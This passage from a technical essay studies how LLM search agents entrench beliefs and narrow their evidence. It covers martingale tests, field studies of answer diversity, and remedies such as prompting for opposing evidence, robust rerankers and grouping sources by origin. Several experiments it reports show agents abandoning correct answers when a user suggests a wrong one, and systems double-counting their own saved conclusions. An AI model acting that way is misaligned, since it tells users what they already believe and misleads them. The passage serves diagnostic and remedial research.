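Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1-nano played 100 people and an authority they consulted. In a run about the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions started in two clusters and were tightly packed after 200 rounds. The researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, so the result shows that the loop can narrow opinions but is weak evidence about real users.

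Their evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed lower, though in some cases it rose. Such a drop can have other causes. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (Liu, 2026) withdrew an earlier finding that conservative Reddit users began writing more alike after ChatGPT appeared. The similarity measure had varied with comment length. With length held fixed across six million comments, ChatGPT's release date looked no different from more than two thousand other dates. Liu studied another site with another measure, so this doesn't refute the WildChat result, but that result would be more convincing if it passed the same checks.

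### Predicting the change from the starting belief

A Bayesian can't expect evidence to raise their confidence in a claim. If someone expected tomorrow's reading to raise their belief from 60% to 70%, they should already be at 70%. This holds for someone listening to Suen's advisers. The person in the example hears "A" 88% of the time, which raises their belief to 86%, and otherwise their belief falls to 33%. The weighted average is 80%, the belief they started with.

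He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the rule into a test that doesn't need the right answers. For a set of questions, they fit the line

$$b_{\text{after}}-b_{\text{before}}=M\,b_{\text{before}}+c$$

The slope $M$ should be zero. With a slope of 0.1, a question the model starts at 80% gains 6 percentage points more than one it starts at 20%.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasts, contested opinions and decisions about whether a conference would accept a paper. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 per reasoning step for forecasts and 0.103 for contested opinions. Asking the models to think critically made little difference overall. Forecasts were also less accurate in the set-ups with larger slopes. The models, which date from 2024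 and 2025, didn't search, so the slope measures how reasoning alone entrenches a belief.

The same test can detect a filter that the reader fails to correct for. In the two-answer example where the filter keeps one in five B documents, a reader who takes documents at face value and starts at 60% for A moves to 75% after an A document and 43% after a B document. If answers believed at 60% are right 60% of the time, an A document comes first 83% of the time, so this reader's average belief in A after one document is almost 70%. A reader who corrects for the filter stays at 60% on average.

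Applying the rule to a search system can go wrong in two ways. The first is poor calibration, because the rule describes what the system itself should expect. If claims it considers 60% likely are true 80% of the time, good evidence will raise those probabilities on average, and the system will look entrenched even if it updates rationally. Overconfidence has the opposite effect and can hide real entrenchment, so testers need to check calibration here too.

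Noise in the measured prior also pushes the slope down. Suppose a tester estimates each prior from 50 closed-book runs, and the true priors average 50% with a standard deviation of 25 points. The noise alone would produce a slope of about −0.06, enough to cancel much of the effect that He and colleagues found. The tester can remove this error by using one batch of runs for the prior on the right of the equation and a separate batch to calculate the change.

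### What field studies of variety measure

Real readers have not clearly ended up with a narrower range of information. In late 2024, the *Washington Post* randomly gave some of its website users an AI answer, citing up to five articles, above the usual search results. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed the results for 37,561 readers and measured each reader's effective number of topics, which is 4 for someone who reads about four topics equally and lower if they read about some more than others. The average was 5.55 with AI answers and 4.58 without. Readers given AI answers also had more topics in common with one another.

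Much of this increase comes from counting the AI answers. Lee and colleagues counted an answer shown on the screen as covering all the topics of the articles it cites, whether or not anyone read the answer. When they counted only the articles people opened, they detected no change in how concentrated each reader's topics were. The search covered only one newspaper's archive, which limits how far any system could narrow or widen the sources.

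Comparisons with ordinary web search are less favourable to AI. For *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 systems about 155 topics in 200 different ways and grouped the resulting 70 million claims by meaning. They estimated the effective number of different claims per topic as 3,110 for Google's top 40 pages and 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied system. Search was therefore at least 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, and GPT-5 about 16% less varied than search. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), wrongly gives the second figure as 18.7%.

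Wright and colleagues also found that giving a model search results made its claims more varied, and that newer models were generally more varied than older ones. Neither result suggests a steady collapse so far. However, the score measures variety rather than accuracy, so invented claims would also raise it.

In *From Searchable to Non-Searchable*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 234,839 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 to 2025. For questions that a search engine could have answered, ChatGPT's answers were slightly less varied than Google's results, with scores of 1.027 and 1.052 based on distances between embeddings. Liu's experience with text length is a reason to treat such a small gap cautiously.

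Users' own messages became 4.6% less varied by the seventieth turn of a conversation. More varied answers tended to precede more varied messages, but the link was weak. An increase of one standard deviation in an answer's variety went with a 0.5% increase in the variety of the user's next message. People also naturally settle on a subject as they talk, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that their thinking narrowed.

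Over longer periods, the results differ by product. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that Bing Copilot users pursued about 10–30% fewer kinds of tasks and subjects late in their use than at the start. In WildChat, light and moderate users explored more over time, while heavy users didn't change.

All these studies measure breadth rather than agreement with a prior. The *Washington Post* result doesn't rule out an echo chamber in the sense used here, because someone can read that caffeine helps memory, sport, mood and driving and still see only one side of each topic. The gap between GPT-5 and Google doesn't establish an echo chamber either, because someone who reads only about memory may see both a favourable trial and a null result.

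### A test for repeated use

Finding out whether a particular system narrows over time requires running it repeatedly and controlling what carries over. The tester can use the balanced collections described earlier, ask each question ten times in sequence, and compare these versions:

| Version | What carries over to the next run | What rising confidence would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh start | Nothing | Ordinary variation between runs |
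| Saved conclusion, search off | The system's note of its answer | Double counting |
| Saved source ratings | Its ratings of sources, without its answer | Trust based on agreement |
| Published answer | An article written from its answer, added to the collection | Preference for its own content or style |

With search off, the system gets no new evidence, so any steady rise in confidence is an error. When testing the published answer, the tester should also include an article by the same model that argues the opposite. If the system cites both articles equally often, it is probably selecting for its own style. If it cites the one that matches its answer more often, it is filtering by agreement.

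In the versions that search, the tester should record confidence and the mix of documents separately for each run. If the system opens opposing documents at half the rate of agreeing ones in every run while its confidence climbs from 60% to 95%, the filter is constant and the system is accumulating one-sided evidence. If that ratio instead falls from a half to a tenth, the search is narrowing. The tester should repeat each ten-run sequence at least 20 times from the same start, because sequences that end in certainty about opposite answers can average out to what looks like healthy doubt.

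## Choosing a remedy and checking that it works

A remedy has to fit the stage at which the system loses counter-evidence. Xiao and Yu's experiments illustrate this because agents that failed at different stages received the same two instructions.

### Telling the agent to look for opposing documents

Xiao and Yu kept the user's wrong suggestion in place and added one sentence to the agent's standing instructions. They told the agent either to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering, or to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The table gives the change in percentage points from the result with the same wrong suggestion and no added sentence.

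| Model | Seek opposing evidence: surfaced | Opened | Accuracy | Read both sides: surfaced | Opened | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +35.0 | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.5 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +9.5 | +22.5 | +23.0 | −8.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | 0.0 | +1.5 | +30.1 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +0.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +0.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
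| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | +0.5 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Luna, Sol and Qwen3-Next had lost accuracy because they didn't find or open the opposing documents. When the instruction to seek opposing evidence led the models to open those documents again, their accuracy rose by about as much as how often they opened them. Sol recovered almost all of its 42-point loss.

The instruction to read both sides worked about half as well for Luna and Sol and did almost nothing for Qwen3-Next. The wording probably explains part of this. An agent that has searched only for Maren Corvane has seen one candidate, so it can obey by opening a single document. Qwen3-Next's searches also returned fewer opposing documents, perhaps because it spent some of its eight tool calls on opening documents instead of searching.

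GLM-5 gained 30.1 points with almost no change in opening. It had lost 21.2 points when the user suggested an answer, so the instruction did more than reverse that loss. GLM-5 chose no answer in about a fifth of runs even when the user suggested nothing, and the instruction may have made it choose one more often.

MiniMax opened more opposing documents and became less accurate. It already had trouble with conflicting documents, and reading more of them may have given it more chances to make mistakes. Since GLM-5 and MiniMax both failed mainly after opening the documents, knowing the stage of failure wasn't enough to predict whether the instruction would help. Xiao and Yu describe these runs as exploratory and treat matching remedies to stages as a hypothesis.

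They also tested the instructions only with wrong suggestions. An agent that looks for evidence against a true belief will sometimes find it, and may then abandon a correct answer.

Jhaveri and colleagues tried more specific prompts in their number game, including two from research on people. In Think-in-Opposites, the model picks a property of the last three numbers and proposes numbers with the opposite property. After 12, −36, −36, it might pick the repeated number as the property and propose three different numbers. In Dual-Goal, the model guesses two rules, one for sets labelled DAX and one for all other sets, labelled MED. The game answers with these labels instead of yes or no, so a set that breaks the guessed rule is an example of the other one.

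The six model configurations that reason before answering found the rule in 42% of games without either prompt and 56% with one, averaged over the two prompts. The other five configurations averaged 19% without either prompt, 25% with Think-in-Opposites and 13% with Dual-Goal. Qwen3-32B without reasoning fell from 33% to 10% under Dual-Goal, so a prompt that helps a reasoning model can hurt the performance of a cheaper, non-reasoning one.

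Jhaveri and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models to make the same proposals without the Think-in-Opposites prompt that they had made with it. The trained models did better than the originals in a different game about working out which objects switch on a machine, but not as well as untrained models given the prompt. The smaller trained model solved 60% of one set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 33% for the original, when each was told that its answers were wrong and allowed up to five retries. None of these tasks involved searching documents, so the benefit for a search agent is untested.

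### Changing the results

A developer can also keep the query and change the results it returns. Leung and Urminsky first tested whether people could correct for a narrow search themselves. They assigned 431 people to search for either caffeine's benefits or its risks, and the two groups' average beliefs then differed by 1.67 points on a seven-point scale. Asking people before the search how the opposite term might change their beliefs reduced the gap to 0.87, about half its original size.

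They then built their own search engine and changed its results without telling users. In one study, 193 people used it to research caffeine. Some saw the results for their own search term, while others saw those results alternating with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". The average belief was 4.22 in the first group and 4.72 in the second. In a study of 770 people, showing results that covered both sides raised the average belief about how thinking abilities change with age from 3.28 to 3.88. Another 793 people asked a chatbot about the same subject, and prompting it to give a balanced answer instead of the most relevant one raised the average from 3.40 to 3.98.

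People found the broader results and answers about as useful and relevant as the narrow ones, which weakens the objection that users only want what they asked for. But the studies measured whether beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate. A deliberately balanced list would mislead readers on a question where nearly all the good evidence is on one side.

Alternating the results may also be too weak a remedy. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of documents on each side and the user's query returns only agreeing ones. If half of a ten-result list comes from a neutral query, the list will average 7.5 agreeing documents and 2.5 opposing ones, so the system keeps opposing documents at a third of the rate of agreeing ones. That is below the threshold of one half given earlier for documents that are right two times in three.

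Another option is to train a reranker to resist slanted questions, as Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did with CoRM-RAG in *Beyond Semantic Relevance*. A language model rewrote about 10,000 factual questions in five ways each, adding false premises, mistaken beliefs or irrelevant remarks. One example is "Steve Jobs still runs Apple today, who's the CEO?" A second model answered the rewritten questions using one document at a time. Each document's score was the share of a question's versions that the model answered correctly with that document, and the reranker learned to predict this score.

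An 8-billion-parameter model answered 52.6% of 3,610 slanted test questions correctly with CoRM-RAG and 40.9% with an ordinary reranker. On neutral questions, the figures were 53.9% and 46.1%. A simpler reranker trained on slanted questions reached 48.0% on the slanted test, so the training questions probably explain more of the gain than the scoring method. The system can also use the score to decline questions, and when it declined the lowest-scoring fifth, its accuracy on the rest rose to 62.0%.

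The training protects mainly against the kinds of error it includes. When Liu and colleagues left out false premises, accuracy on questions with false premises fell from 50.2% to 45.4%. Leaving out mistaken beliefs lowered accuracy on questions with those beliefs from 53.5% to 45.2%. The scoring method can also give a useless document a high score if the model already knew the answer. A reranker can only reorder what the search found, so it can't help when a slanted query finds no opposing documents.

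### Getting documents opened

Returning more results seems to do little by itself. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) put a wrong answer into the conversation, usually one the model had given without search, and then let the model search a fixed collection. When each search returned 20 results instead of five, the agents found a larger share of the documents containing the correct answer (up 8.6 percentage points), but their accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (95% interval −5.0 to 6.0).

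Putting a document with the answer at the top of the first results page didn't solve the problem, because the agents often didn't open it. When the researchers instead put the decisive passage in the prompt, accuracy was higher than with a neutral passage, by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron, both open-weight models. These tests used only about 25 questions per model.

A live system can't identify the decisive passage, but it can open the top few results automatically instead of leaving the choice to the agent. This uses up context, and it may not be enough. In 19 of 51 runs with the decisive passage already in the prompt, Nemotron kept searching until it ran out of calls and gave no answer. So a developer may also need a rule that makes the agent stop and answer.

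### Weighing what the system has read

If a model has the right documents and still answers wrongly, the easiest remedy to try is hiding its earlier guess. Pagadala and colleagues gave models the same passages containing the correct answer, with and without the models' own wrong answer in the conversation. When the wrong answer was stated confidently, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 points. When a user insisted on the wrong answer, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss, which declined to answer more often than it repeated the mistake.

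A system could therefore pass the question and the documents to a fresh session that hasn't seen the guess. That session still has the model's own prior. It also loses any useful facts in the user's message, such as a dose or a date, so the developer should remove only the opinion and pass on the rest.

Having several copies of the model debate the answer is less promising. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, warn that similar models tend to reinforce one another's errors. Their alternative measures how a model's internal activity differs between prompts that lean in opposite directions, shifts the activity along that difference by several amounts, and blends the resulting outputs. They report that it matches or beats debate with much less computation. The method requires access to the model's internals, so developers can't use it on models they can reach only through a company's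 interface.

**Correcting for a known filter.** A program can make this correction outside the model once the tester has measured the filter. Let $p$ be how often documents are right and $k$ the rate at which opposing documents get through relative to agreeing ones. The program multiplies the likelihood ratios at face value, then multiplies the odds on the system's prior answer by the following factor once for every document read, whichever side the document supports:

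$$c=\frac{(1-p)+pk}{p+(1-p)k}$$

Suppose an agent starts at 60%, opens four agreeing documents and one opposing one, and has a measured $k$ of 0.25. If documents are right two times in three, taking them at face value gives odds of 1.5 × 2³ = 12, or 92%. The correction factor for each document is 2/3, and applying it five times lowers the odds to about 1.6, or 61%, so the five documents should barely change the agent's belief. If $k$ is really 0.5, the answer should be 80%, so it's better to report a range than a single figure. The correction removes unjustified confidence but can't recover the evidence that the filter blocked.

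One remedy is to count original sources instead of documents, since several pages may repeat one study. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had passed a check of the final answer. In 33.2% of them, the assistant cited several pages that traced back to a single original source.

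To avoid counting the same evidence more than once, the system can group pages that share a trial name, a press release or the same unusual figures, and give each group one likelihood ratio. Suppose it finds five articles about one favourable caffeine trial and three independent null results. Counting every article separately gives odds of 1.5 × 2⁵ ÷ 2³ = 6, or 86% for yes, while counting the five articles as one result gives 1.5 × 2 ÷ 2³ = 0.375, or 27%.

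For numerical reports that overlap only partly, a rough equivalent number of independent reports is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two reports' errors. With $\rho = 0.3$, twenty reports are worth about three independent ones, and no number of reports is worth more than 3.3.

Grouping also affects the correction for the filter. If a filter lets through one opposing article in five, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five articles about an opposing trial gets through. The tester should therefore measure pass rates for origins as well as for documents.

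Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to judge citations, independence and the handling of conflicts, then used its judgements to train another model to write answers from a fixed set of documents. The average rating from an independent model rose from 2.83 to 4.19 on a scale from 1 to 7. The training did not reward correctness, so the higher rating shows better use of sources rather than more accurate answers. Grouping pages by origin can fail when their common origin is hidden.

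**Using outside signs of quality.** The system can weight each document by the kind of source and the method behind the claim. If randomised trials are right 80% of the time and caffeine sellers' pages are right 55% of the time, each trial has a likelihood ratio of 4 and each page has a ratio of 1.2, so it would take about seven independent pages to match one trial. The developer should set these figures from past questions with known answers, before seeing which side each document supports. The method fails when a source imitates the signs of quality, as partisan sites that look like local newspapers do.

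### Keeping the system's own output out of the evidence

When the system retrieves a conclusion it saved earlier, it should treat that conclusion as a summary of old evidence. Each saved conclusion needs a label saying that the system wrote it and a list of the documents it is based on. The system gives a retrieved conclusion a likelihood ratio of 1, so retrieving it doesn't change the system's beliefs.

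The list of documents matters because labelling the note doesn't prevent all double counting. Suppose a system moves from 60% to 75% after reading a trial and saves 75% as its new starting point. If it finds the same trial next week and counts it again, it will reach 86%. It can avoid this by checking the trial against the list, or by recomputing from the original prior and all the documents.

Published output is harder to control. A developer can keep copies of everything the system publishes and exclude close matches from future searches. Druck and Smith's simulations support exclusion, since the answers didn't collapse when the models' own articles stayed out of the references. But text matching will miss an answer that a user paraphrases and posts under another name. Grouping pages by origin offers some protection, because a page with no source beyond a chatbot's answer adds no new evidence.

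Excluding the system's reports can also discard real work, because a report may be the only record of the result of a new analysis the system ran. In that case, the system should keep the data and count them once.

### Whether wider exposure can backfire

Several of these remedies expose the system to more opposing documents, which can make beliefs less accurate in the sampling model. The agent may also learn less from each report, because more of the reports it draws will come from low-type sources. Removing the filter doesn't fix the underlying problem, which is that the agent can't observe the quality of its sources.

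But a retrieval system can read more than one report. In the earlier worked example, even a perfect filter that accepted only high-type reports would leave an error variance of 1/3 after one report. Four independent, unfiltered reports leave 0.30, even if the reader weights them equally. Filtering by agreement is much less effective than a perfect filter, because even at the best radius it raises the share of high-type reports from 50% to only about 55%.

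This reply depends on the reports' errors being independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, no number of equally weighted unfiltered reports can match one high-type report. A system that widens its search therefore also needs to group documents by origin.

Wider exposure may not help if the filter stays the same. Bowen and colleagues found that polarisation can get worse as people gain social connections, if they misjudge how their friends select news and the news is of poor quality. For a search agent, raising the limit from five documents to fifty without changing a slanted query would have a similar effect.

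In the experiments with language models, Sol became much more accurate when it saw more opposing documents, whereas MiniMax became less accurate. The sampling model therefore gives most reason for caution with a system that reads only one or two documents or weighs conflicting ones badly. Widening the search makes sense for a system that can read many documents, as long as it also weighs each one by its origin and quality.

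### Two systems and their retests

Suppose a system surfaces an opposing document in 75% of neutral runs but only 35% of runs where the user suggests a wrong answer. It opens nearly every opposing document it surfaces. This 40-point drop resembles Sol's, so the first remedy to try is the instruction to seek opposing evidence. If that isn't enough, the developer can add an automatic query that omits the user's suggested answer.

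The retest should use new questions, because wording adjusted on the old ones may not work as well on others. The tester runs each question with and without the remedy, in the neutral, wrong-belief and correct-belief versions. In the wrong-belief version, surfacing should return to about 75%, and accuracy should rise with it. If the remedy turns 150 wrong answers right and 10 right answers wrong on 400 questions, the gain is 35 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 30 to 40.

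The correct-belief version is used to check whether the remedy does harm. A reasonable standard here is Xiao and Yu's, which treats a difference as negligible only if its 90% interval lies entirely within 5 points of zero. If the remedy changes whether the answer is right on a tenth of the 400 questions, that interval extends about 2.6 points either side of the estimate, so a measured loss of 2 points would pass but a loss of 3 would not. If surfacing recovers but accuracy doesn't, the system has a second problem at a later stage.

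Now suppose another system opens an opposing document in 75% of runs whether or not the user suggests an answer, but a wrong suggestion still lowers its accuracy by 20 points. More searching is unlikely to fix this. The developer should group the documents by origin, label each source with its type and date, and have a fresh session answer from them without seeing the user's opinion. The instruction to seek opposing evidence is also worth trying because it helped GLM-5, but given MiniMax's result, the developer should test it before adopting it.

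For this retest, the tester should save the documents from each run and give both the old and new versions the same set, so that differences in search can't affect the result. The new version should be about as accurate with the user's suggestion as without it. The test also needs questions where the user is right and the opposing documents are weak, such as anecdotes that contradict a large trial. If the new version abandons the right answer on those questions, it now gives weak evidence too much weight, and the developer should try a different model for the reading stage.
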